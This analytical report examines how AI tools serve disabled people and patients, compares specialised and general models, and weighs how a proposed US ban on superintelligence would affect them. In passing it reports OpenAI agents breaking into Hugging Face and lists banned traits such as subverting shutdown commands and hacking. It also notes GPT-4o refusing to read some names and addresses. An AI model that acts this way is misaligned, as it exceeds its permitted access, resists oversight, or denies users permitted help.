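Not all the failures were due to a lack of ability. The app refused to read names and addresses to some users but read other users their salaries and medical labels. A company could make that behaviour consistent without a more capable model. Mirchandani reports in *AI can describe a picture* (2026) that researchers at the University of Maryland found Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the detail the user wants. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest training models on conversations between blind people and skilled human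 assistants, and letting users adjust how the app responds.

Newer models than GPT-4o may make fewer mistakes, but AI still can't do everything a human assistant can. Aira, a company that connects blind people with trained assistants, now also offers AI it developed with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Aira's chief executive said that some tasks, such as counting the stairs left in a staircase, were still too difficult for AI, according to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026). Aira is therefore keeping its few hundred human assistants.

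### Answers that users cannot check

A blind person often has no quick way to tell that a photo description is wrong, so the same error rate does more harm than it would to a sighted person, who can look at the photo.

Alharbi and colleagues found that blind people checked AI descriptions in many ways, such as shaking tins to hear what was inside, feeling the fabric of a shirt, comparing two apps, or asking someone nearby. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Another could tell from the feel of the packaging that an item identified as an "ice pop" was corn on the cob. These checks work when the user already has some idea of the answer. They are much less useful for checking the dose on an unfamiliar bottle, which feels the same whatever dose is printed on it.

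Blind people don't trust the apps unconditionally. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%." But when the AI made a mistake with something less important, participants tended to blame their own aim or lighting, which would let a bad model keep a good reputation. In the diary study, users gave low trust ratings to only about 6% of the entries they rated, although more than a fifth of the answers to their questions were wrong. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that people missed many of the errors. All the participants had experience with such apps, and beginners might miss more.

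The same problem may appear in a much larger survey. For *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans who use AI, on behalf of the American Foundation for the Blind. Disabled users thought AI image descriptions were more accurate than nondisabled users did, but thought automatic captions were less accurate. Sighted people can compare a description with the picture, which may explain the first result. Disabled users may also be more generous because the alternative is often no description.

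More intelligence would only partly reduce the danger from an app's mistakes. The app can also reduce it by admitting uncertainty. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that blind people became more sceptical when shown several AI descriptions of the same image that disagreed with one another. Developers can show such disagreements with existing models, and they can also program the app to pass a question to a human volunteer when it can't answer reliably.

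Specialised systems are still better at some tasks. A survey of navigation aids, *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), describes smart glasses that use sounds in each ear to guide the wearer's hand to any object they name. The glasses' own software finds the object. In a direct comparison, the glasses were faster than a general model running in a data centre and less likely to send the hand in the wrong direction. The survey concludes that reliability holds these aids back more than capability does. This fits the evidence on guiding people to objects, but reliability and capability overlap somewhat, since a model that misreads a pill bottle lacks a capability too.

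### Recognising unusual speech

Voice control is most useful to people who can't easily type, but many of them also have dysarthria, slurred or slow speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles used for speaking. Ordinary speech recognition is trained mainly on typical voices. Its word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that this rate is often above 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and above 60% for people with severe dysarthria, a level at which dictating a message usually doesn't work.

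Developers can fix much of this by fine-tuning the speech recogniser on the user's own voice. Google's Project Euphonia tested the method on 432 people with disordered speech, each of whom recorded at least 300 short phrases. In 2021 the project reported that adaptation cut the word error rate from about 31% to 4.6%. The adapted models did better than professional listeners who didn't know the speaker. But the participants were reading phrases aloud, and conversation is harder to recognise. Recording hundreds of phrases is also tiring for someone who struggles to speak, and a person whose illness is progressing may need to do it again.

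The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois leads with support from several large technology companies, is trying to avoid that burden. It collects recordings from many people with speech disabilities to train models that work for new speakers. Its 2025 competition gave researchers more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025). The winning team got about 8% of words wrong, although that average includes people whose speech was only mildly affected.

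Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates for dysarthric speech fell threefold while those for typical speech fell fivefold, so general progress in speech recognition left people with dysarthria relatively further behind. They gained when someone collected recordings of speech like theirs. Speech recognition is a specialised task even when the software can recognise thousands of voices, so a ban on superintelligence would probably not affect it.

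### Restoring speech with an implant

Some people can no longer speak clearly enough for any speech recogniser, but their brains still send commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, which a speech implant can read. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, June 2026) reports the longest and most practical use of such an implant so far. The participant is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech.

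When he tries to speak, a neural network called a decoder turns the electrical activity into sounds. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates the probability of each of the 39 sounds of American English. Those estimates are uncertain, so a language model works out which words he most likely meant, from a vocabulary of 125,000. In outline, the system looks for the words that score highest on

P(words | brain signals) ∝ P(brain signals | words) × P(words)

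The decoder provides the first term on the right and the language model provides the second. One sentence the man said through the system was "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". Suppose the brain signals had fitted "hat" twice as well as "hot", but "hot" was a thousand times as common as "hat" after "I am getting". The system would still rate "hot" 500 times as likely.

The first language model is simple and scores each word based on the few words before it. It runs while the man is speaking and keeps several possible sentences. When he finishes, a large language model rescores them, taking the whole sentence into account, and the final text appears about two seconds later. He can read it on the screen and correct it by looking at buttons, a check that a blind person using a description app doesn't have.

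Progress has been quick. The table combines earlier results from *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* with those of Card and colleagues, plus a few details from the original studies. The 2024 and 2026 rows describe the same man, who in 2026 was repeating sentences shown on a screen.

| Reported | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
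|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 15 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | About 1,000 | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | 125,000 | About 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| 2026, moving the mouth silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

Everyday conversation was harder than the test. Over nearly two years the man produced 183,060 sentences at home, at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven using his old methods. He marked strictly, and rated 53% of the sentences as completely right at once. If the errors fell at random, the system would have got about 94% of words right, compared with 99% in the test. The system was still good enough for him to keep a full-time job. He also moves a cursor by imagining hand movements, so he can use websites himself.

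The implant needs language models, but not the latest ones. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that, in a Chinese study, a model that looks at only three words or characters at a time raised accuracy from 61.5% to 73.1%. The study tested so few sentences that the true gain could be much smaller or larger. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* reports that adding GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, improved a device that spells out words from signals on the scalp.

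Card and colleagues' software ran on computers in the man's home, and training the newer decoder took 24 to 36 hours on one gaming graphics card. At the card's top speed, that would be about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the 10^25 in the House bill. The remaining obstacles are mostly physical. Wires pass through the man's skull, and the equipment takes carers about 20 minutes to set up each day and is too bulky to take out of the house. It has also worked this well for only one person, so nobody yet knows how many others it would help.

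### Sign language and website agents

Sign languages are much harder for AI than speech. They have their own grammar, which uses the face and the space around the signer as well as the hands, and they have no widely used written form for a model to learn from. In 2023 Google researchers gathered about 1,000 hours of American Sign Language videos with English captions, the largest collection at the time. Their best system scored 12.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Google describes translations that score between 10 and 19 as hard to get the gist of.

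Later systems did better, and in 2025 Google announced a dedicated model, SignGemma, but published scores were still far below what I'd expect of a usable interpreter. Deaf researchers have also questioned the aims of this work. In 2024 Aashaka Desai and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on AI for sign language and found that too many focused on communication barriers as hearing people imagine them, using data that didn't represent Deaf signers. More and better recordings might fix that, but more computing power wouldn't.

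Agents could do the most for people who can't use their hands or whose screen readers don't work on badly designed websites. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this until it has finished a task such as booking an appointment. In 2024 the best model completed about 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, while people completed about 72%. By early 2026 leading developers were reporting scores close to the human figure. A general model is essential because the agent has to work on any website.

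Those scores don't show that disabled people can depend on agents, and there seem to be no good published trials of this. Small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step form without a mistake only 82% of the time. A sighted person who can't type could check the form before submitting it, but a blind person would have to rely on the agent's own account of what it had done, or go back to the page with the screen reader that couldn't handle it in the first place. In a YouGov survey that Silverman and colleagues cite, 53% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to take actions, compared with 41% who had little or no trust in it to provide information.

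### Which tools need a general model

| Tool | What it needs | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|
| Reading print, barcodes and colours | Specialised model | Awkward layouts and unlisted products |
| Guiding a hand to an object | Specialised model | Reliability |
| Recognising unusual speech | Specialised model, ideally adapted to the speaker | Too few recordings |
| Speech implant | Specialised decoder and a modest language model | Surgery and bulky equipment |
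| Answering any question about a photo | Present-day general model | Errors that the user can't see |
| Operating websites | Present-day general model, working as an agent | Errors over many steps |
| Translating sign language | Something better than today's systems | Too little good data |
| Counting the stairs ahead | Something better than today's systems | Reliability |

The specialised tools mostly convert one signal into another, such as sound into text or brain activity into words. The user supplies the meaning, so a fairly narrow device can give a paralysed man access to the whole internet. Description apps and agents have to interpret whatever input they receive, which is much harder to do with a set of separate programs.

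A strict rule that allowed only narrow AI would therefore take away tools that many disabled people already use. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, 44% of disabled people had used AI to describe images, compared with 26% of others. Few campaigners want a rule this strict, and the effect of a pause on services built on frontier models would depend on its wording. None of the tools in the table clearly needs superintelligence. The last two need something better than people have now, but matching ordinary human skill would be enough, since most sighted adults can count stairs and many people can interpret sign language.

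Disabled people would still have some help without the general models. Be My Eyes (2026) has more than 10 million volunteers for about a million blind and low-vision users. But people may not want a stranger to see a pregnancy test or a bank statement, and a volunteer can't be on hand for every small question.

### What disability organisations want

No major disability organisation appears to have taken a public position for or against a ban on superintelligence, so people on either side who claim to speak for disabled people are guessing.

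For existing AI, Silverman and colleagues recommend government guardrails on its use in important decisions, along with rules on privacy, accuracy and accessibility. They also want developers to "maximize AI development to meet the specific access needs of people with disabilities". A pause on advanced models could conflict with that aim, but a ban limited to superintelligence probably wouldn't. Their concern about important decisions clearly stems from refusals of health care, in which AI increasingly plays a part. Disabled participants in the survey were almost three times as likely as others to have had a health insurer or provider refuse them care in the past two years, though the survey doesn't show how many of these refusals involved AI.

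The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* criticises a 2026 law that delays some of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI. It welcomes the law's ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or images of child abuse, but says such an important ban should have gone through a more careful legislative process. The Forum is therefore willing to support banning a kind of AI when the harm is specific and present. This doesn't show whether it would support banning a system that nobody has built.

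Other groups care most about who makes the decisions. In a poll of 1,032 disabled adults in the UK for the Business Disability Forum, 40% said that involving disabled people in design and testing was a key way to make AI more accessible (Tarre, 2026, *Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access*). In *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026) accept that generative AI can help disabled people with draining tasks such as planning and outlining, but they object that companies have introduced it with little public say and explore the case for refusing to use it. A superintelligence ban would answer part of that complaint, since the Statement on Superintelligence demands "strong public buy-in". But the same principle would require legislators to consult disabled people before restricting models they use every day.

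### Barriers that better AI would not remove

More than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a communication app, and nearly a billion of them can't get it, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Almost one billion children and adults with disabilities and older persons* (2022). In some poor countries only 3% of the people who need such products have them, compared with 90% in some wealthy countries, according to MEDBOX's *Global Report on assistive technology*. About two-thirds of users paid for their products themselves. UNICEF (2022) estimates that 3.5 billion people will need assistive products by 2050 as populations age.

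Most of those products need no AI. If someone lacks a wheelchair because nobody will pay for one, a more capable model would not help.

Phone apps are cheaper to distribute, and some are free. Mark Sedky, a blind 20-year-old from Egypt, taught himself to code after developers abroad ignored his emails, and built ScribeMe, an app that describes the user's surroundings. It works in about 20 languages, including Arabic, which he says no rival product supported, according to The Siasat Daily's *Blind Egyptian coder's AI app helps others 'see' the world*. The basic version is free, but the full one costs $20 a month, which many blind people in poorer countries couldn't afford.

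Bad design creates some of the need for AI. Silverman and colleagues found that disabled people struggled with AI training courses that required a mouse, and with automated job tests that made them turn off their assistive software. An employer could fix such a test this year by changing the software. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 49% of blind and low-vision riders found the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders.

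The medicine label is a similar case. European Union law requires the box to carry the medicine's name in braille, so people who read braille can identify it without relying on an app that might misread the label. But many blind people don't read braille, and knowing the name isn't enough to know how many tablets to take. For that, they still need a pharmacist, a volunteer or an app that reads the number correctly.

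## Whether specialised tools can be developed without ever more general ones

An app that correctly reads the number on a medicine box might come from a better general model or from a program built only for labels. Supporters of a ban tend to assume that developers could always take the specialised route. Whether they could depends on how much specialised AI relies on general AI, and the answer may differ for existing tools, better versions of them, and new kinds of tool. A mammogram reader would go on working if all research on general models stopped tonight. It is less clear whether its successors would keep improving, or whether developers would build another tool as unexpected as Be My AI.

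### Medical questions

Medical text gives the clearest evidence that general AI can overtake specialised AI. In Nori and colleagues' *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), GPT-4 beat medical models with the help of better prompting. Newer general models have stayed ahead. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models, and the general ones consistently did better than the medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model.

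That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the medical models are much smaller. *Medmarks* (2026) compares each medical model with the general model it was built from, and finds that medical training helped on most of the datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the improvement at about 17% for one small model and 20% for another. But the best average score in that study went to Qwen3-8B, a small general model from the Chinese company Alibaba with no medical tuning.

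Medical training improves a given model, but a developer may gain more by waiting for the next general model. If a law froze general models, developers could still tune the last permitted one for medicine. After that, they would have to rely on better medical data and training methods for further gains.

One recent comparison favoured a specialised tool over general ones. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians. In their own specialities, 149 other American doctors then compared answers two at a time, without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five measures. On accuracy, its share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of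 losses.

The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. On questions from another source, OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy fell to 14 points. The doctors also spent a median of about two minutes on each pair, hardly long enough to check an unfamiliar claim against the research. OpenEvidence's biggest advantage was in the quality of its sources, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from what it searches and how it presents the results. Feng and colleagues conclude only that customisation can make a tool much more useful to a particular group of people. Hospitals could keep customising tools with existing models.

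### Mathematics and programming contests

Contests make it easier to follow the two approaches over time, because every entrant faces the same problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six hard problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Together they fell one point short of a gold medal. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, enough for gold. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes how researchers solved five problems with publicly available models by having each model check and revise its own proofs.

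*Aristotle* (2025) describes a specialised system that also solved five problems in 2025 and produced proofs that a computer could verify. But it used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and sketched its proofs informally first, so it was hardly developed separately from general models.

In 2026 the specialised models were general models with further training. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Nvidia's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra on proofs. Working together on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, these two versions and the original model scored 30 out of 42, one point above the threshold for gold.

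Programming contests went much the same way. For the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for choosing among thousands of attempted solutions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this system scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model with no contest strategy, and it scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. By September 2026 a specialised model was ahead again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron, trained for that year's olympiad, that beat the highest human score.

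Specialists keep regaining the lead because their developers start from the latest general model. If general models had stopped at GPT-4o, nobody could have built the 2026 systems in the same way. This is a serious problem for the view that specialised AI would carry on as before without general progress. But programming contests suit specialised training unusually well. Developers can train a model on a vast number of attempts because a computer can tell within seconds whether a program works, but nobody can score a proposed cause of Alzheimer's disease that quickly.

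### Proteins

General models have not overtaken specialised ones at predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, in a blind contest to predict structures that laboratories hadn't yet published. AlphaFold 2 is the best single piece of evidence that a major medical tool can be developed without a powerful general model.

Six years later, the two kinds of AI "remain separate", according to Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), who are trying to combine them in *Calpha*. They started with a version of Qwen, Alibaba's general language model. When a user wants a structure, the model sends a signal that switches on a specialised protein-folding module, which works from the language model's internal representation of the sequence. So the general model still needs a specialised part to predict structures. The protein training also lowered the model's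 score on 350 questions of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reasoning in words improves the predicted structures.

Protein models did use ideas from language models. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other, which became widespread through machine translation. The influence is even clearer in protein language models, which learn by predicting missing amino acids, much as a chatbot learns by predicting words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that one of them, ESMFold, predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins without first comparing each one with its relatives in other species.

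### Scans and photographs

Specialised models also still lead at finding small abnormalities on scans. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly judged whether a mammogram showed cancer 52.8% of the time, against 82.3% for a specialised model on the same collection of images. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models could point to the abnormal part of a chest X-ray. GPT-5 succeeded 49.7% of the time, a specialised network from 2022 59.9%, and radiologists 80.1%. MedGemma, a general language model that Google had adapted for medicine, succeeded only 17.7% of the time, so medical training alone does not explain the older network's lead.

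General models seem to have more trouble finding an abnormality than judging it. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), some general models did about as well as the radiologists after researchers outlined the suspicious areas on the mammograms by hand. The researchers warn that some of the images may have been in the models' training data.

With ordinary photographs, though, general models can beat medical ones. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) compared models on new pictures of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both higher than the medical models. MedGemma did no better than the non-medical model it was built from. This is probably because wound photos resemble millions of pictures on the internet, while most mammograms and brain scans stay in hospital archives.

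Researchers at the University of Michigan had such an archive. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain scans from about 450,000 patients, each with a radiologist's report. It answers questions about a scan and writes reports. Across 17 sets of questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what had caused it, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points. The gap was larger on children's scans, where Neuro-VL got 89.2% right and GPT-5.4 got 61.8%.

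Neuro-VL was also much harder to mislead. When the question named the wrong disease instead of the right one, the share of GPT-5.4's answers compatible with the true diagnosis fell from 99.6% to 44.5%, while Neuro-VL's fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. This matters in practice because doctors who ask for a second opinion often already have a diagnosis in mind. But GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when these results came out, and nobody has yet shown that Neuro-VL improves patients' health.

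General models are also catching up on some visual tasks. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can judge if two medical images line up. Only the newest general models did well in most of the tests. Small models trained for the task matched or beat them but did worse when the task changed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra increasingly matches the reference results on tasks that depend on interpreting what an image means, but still falls short on others. Specialised tools for reading scans may therefore keep their lead only while hospitals hold data that the large AI companies don't have.

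### Learning from larger models

Neuro-VL is good evidence for specialised AI, but it depends on general AI. Its language ability comes from Qwen3-8B, the small general model that did well on medical text. The Michigan researchers also needed hundreds of thousands of practice questions about scans, far more than radiologists could have written by hand. They gave the radiologists' reports to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which turned them into questions with worked answers, and doctors helped refine the method. Neuro-VL then learned to give those answers from the images.

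Training one model on another's output in this way has become common. Moshkov and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model from another Chinese company, write and criticise proofs for about 15,800 problems, which gave them nearly 415,000 training examples. Other general models graded the specialised models' work. A developer of specialised AI can therefore depend on general AI for the starting model, the training data and the grading.

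This dependence would be a limited problem under a ban, because developers could still use a larger model that had stopped improving. Qwen3-8B is also small. Based on its size and the 36 trillion or so pieces of text Alibaba trained it on, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the 10^25 in the House bill. A model can also outperform the models that helped train it. GPT-5 models wrote Neuro-VL's training material, yet Neuro-VL reads brain scans better than the later GPT-5.4, because the scans and the radiologists' reports contained information that OpenAI's models lacked.

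Specialised AI also benefits from the money that companies spend on general AI. That spending pays for faster chips and better software, which a university laboratory can use to train a protein model. If a ban ended the race to build larger models, investors might move their money into medical tools, as Tegmark hopes, or out of AI altogether. Nobody has good evidence about which they would do. Existing chips and published methods would remain in either case, and many medical models need very little computing.

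### Whether tools turn into agents

Even if developers can build good tools without more general AI, people may not be content with tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen (2016) made two arguments for this, one about money and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that a person who approves every step slows the work down. If human decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. Branwen gives the example of chess teams made up of humans and computers. The humans at first chose most of the moves, later chose among the computer's suggestions, and eventually contributed mostly mistakes. He also thinks people want results more than advice, since someone who asks for directions wants to arrive.

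On intelligence, Branwen argues that an AI able to act can learn more, because it can choose which data to study, run a program to test an idea, or look something up. He reasons that an agent should in principle do at least as well as a tool, since it could always just answer questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. That condition matters because gaining a new ability can weaken existing ones, as Liu and colleagues found when they taught a language model about proteins.

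The economic pressure varies widely across medicine and accessibility. A scientist's approval hardly delays a six-month experiment in mice, but Branwen's point about wanting results applies strongly to people who can't use their hands and need AI to act for them.

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the economist Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate how much economic growth the world would give up by keeping AI as a tool. In his simulations up to 2045, an economy with autonomous agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one with AI tools, with a median of 2.6. He acknowledges that most of this gap follows from how he set up the model, in which the number of people limits growth with tools, while agents can multiply. He also assumes that the agents are safe, which is the point in dispute. His figures are useful mainly as a sign of how strongly companies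 and governments would want to get round a ban on agents.

Drexler, who proposed a collection of bounded AI services, offers the best reply. He agrees that agents are useful and expects people to build them. But he argues that people value the service, such as a diagnosis or a spacecraft design, and that no service needs every ability at once. Developers could test each part of the collection separately, and independent systems could check one another's work. He thinks a single general agent that improves itself would add little of value and be much harder to control.

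Drexler's reply is reassuring about cures but much less so about safety. He says there is "no bright line" between his services and a dangerous general agent. Very capable services would also make such an agent easier to build, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it. That gives campaigners a reason to want a ban even if Drexler is right about the benefits.

Since 2025, events have partly supported both men. The large AI companies have turned their chatbots into agents that write software and operate computers, as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, says the companies do this because customers want it, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend that. In a worrying example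 of how far such behaviour can go, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

But the specialised tools have not become agents. AlphaFold still only predicts structures. Agents such as the Virtual Lab now use it, much as Drexler expected specialised parts to work together. He didn't foresee that one general model would do so many of the other jobs. The pressure to add autonomy is therefore mainly on general models. A law could restrict them without affecting AlphaFold, though researchers would lose some of the speed they gain when agents use it.

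### Existing tools, better tools and new ones

How a ban would affect future tools depends on how developers make them. The table assumes a ceiling that holds general models at today's level and does not restrict specialised models. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| How developers make the tool | Existing versions | Better versions | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on one kind of data (AlphaFold, mammogram readers) | Survive | Continue as data and methods improve | Appear where someone collects good data |
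| By further training of a general model (Neuro-VL) | Survive | Continue for some years, then slow down | Appear, especially where hospitals have unused records |
| By using a general model directly (photo descriptions) | Survive | Become cheaper and more reliable, with limited gains in ability | Mostly new uses of abilities that models already have |
| By running a general model as an agent | Survive | Come mainly from better software and checks | Hard to predict |

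Forecasts about better versions of existing tools rest on more evidence than forecasts about new kinds of tools. Researchers can see where the next improvement in a scan reader might come from, because they know which data they lack. Nobody at Be My Eyes could have planned for GPT-4's ability to discuss a photograph, since OpenAI had built the model for other reasons. A ceiling on AI capability would end most surprises of that kind. Disabled people would probably lose more than patients, since small companies can turn a new general ability into an app within weeks.

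Specialists also produce unexpected advances. AlphaFold, a new kind of tool, came from a team that chose one biological problem and worked on it for years. If there were a limit on how general AI could become, progress would depend more on someone deciding that a problem deserves such a team. Common diseases would probably attract one, but people with rare diseases or unusual disabilities might wait a long time.

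A ban set at superintelligence would have a much smaller effect than the table suggests. General models could keep improving below that threshold, and developers could keep building specialised tools from them. No one has shown that a specialised tool must be built from or trained by a superintelligent model. The effect would be larger if regulators stopped general models well below the threshold as a precaution.

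### Narrow tools that could do harm

Narrow AI can bring some benefits without general AI, but it can also bring some dangers. Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but someone who wanted to hurt people could use the same predictions to look for them. Some models that help scientists understand viruses or design vaccines could, in principle, also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Drexler warned in general terms that AI services could give more power to people who intend harm, but added that they could also help others detect and resist it.

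Turning a computer design into a weapon would still take skill, materials and equipment. But a biological model can be dangerous without being general or acting on its own, so a ban on superintelligence would not address that danger. Limits on training compute would usually miss it too, since a harmful biological model might need no more computing than AlphaFold did.

General models can add to the risk by helping less skilled people use specialised biological models. Holding general models back might therefore reduce the danger somewhat, but people who already have the skill could still use the biological models.

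Governments worried about this would need separate rules for a small number of biological models. They could check who uses the riskiest ones, keep the most dangerous data out of training, and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders.

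## Whether the law can draw the line: the proposed texts tested on real tools

A government could regulate a handful of risky biological models by naming them, but a ban on superintelligence has to define a system that nobody has built, in words that a judge can apply to systems people already use. How much patients and disabled people would lose depends heavily on that definition.

### How the American definition changed

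Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before they introduced it. The summary defined superintelligence as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* treated the summary's release as the introduction of the bill, so readers could easily mistake the older wording for the final one.

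The definition Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September is narrower. Their release, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

Without "match", the ban no longer automatically covers AGI. "Most domains" is also a harder test than "a broad range", which a good chatbot arguably passes already. The release leaves out the phrase about systems that someone could easily modify, an important omission because a company can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it access to software. The summary also covered AI that could undermine the US government, as a chatbot that writes propaganda might, but the release mentions only overthrowing it, which such a chatbot could hardly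 do.

The new wording doesn't specify which humans the AI has to exceed, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence sets the standard at "all humans". A judge who compared a chatbot with an average adult, who can't read a legal contract in Japanese or list the causes of a low sodium level, might decide that the chatbot was already superintelligent. Compared with the best human experts, no current system would come close to qualifying in most fields. Adding "all" or "expert" would make the standard clear.

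### The six precursor traits

The bill also bans some systems that are not superintelligent. As Schlangen explains in Reason, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, even for use only inside a company.

The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have also mentioned subverting shutdown commands and developing biochemical weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear weapons, according to Common Dreams.

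None of these traits is a medical ability, but a frontier model has many abilities, and the ban applies to what a system can do, whatever its owner uses it for. A model that writes excellent code can speed up AI research, and a hospital that uses the same model to draft letters would still possess a system that can do that. The GPT-4 model behind the first version of Be My AI is probably too weak to display any of the traits. But if Be My Eyes moved to a much better model so that it misread fewer medicine labels, the company might be breaking the law.

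Schlangen thinks the bill would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories are developing today. He cites the press release in which the sponsors say that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". A press release isn't a statute, and a court could decide that "automate" means doing all of AI research without people, which nobody has demonstrated. But "greatly accelerate" is a lower bar. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help, and that comes close to meeting it. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. His reading is probably right for the strongest general models, but it doesn't apply to AlphaFold or AI tools that read mammograms.

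He also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments forbid people to keep explosives at home even if they have caused no harm, and the sponsors fear a harm that nobody could undo.

The wording could also affect research on medical AI, which nobody seems to have intended. The Michigan team behind Neuro-VL, the brain scan model, greatly accelerated a piece of AI research by having GPT-5 models write the model's practice questions. Unless the law distinguishes research on better brain scan readers from research on more powerful general models, the wording would cover both.

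### The pause, and why it covers fine-tuning

The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, they would need the department's approval to deploy one.

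The bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That is true of the pause, but companies often change a chatbot after its release. When Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues tested their photo app, GPT-4o refused to read some people's names and addresses yet read out other people's salaries. A developer would normally correct that with a little more training, which the pause would forbid. The pause might also stop Be My Eyes from rewriting the dozen or so lines of instructions it gives the model, if a regulator decided that new instructions modified the system.

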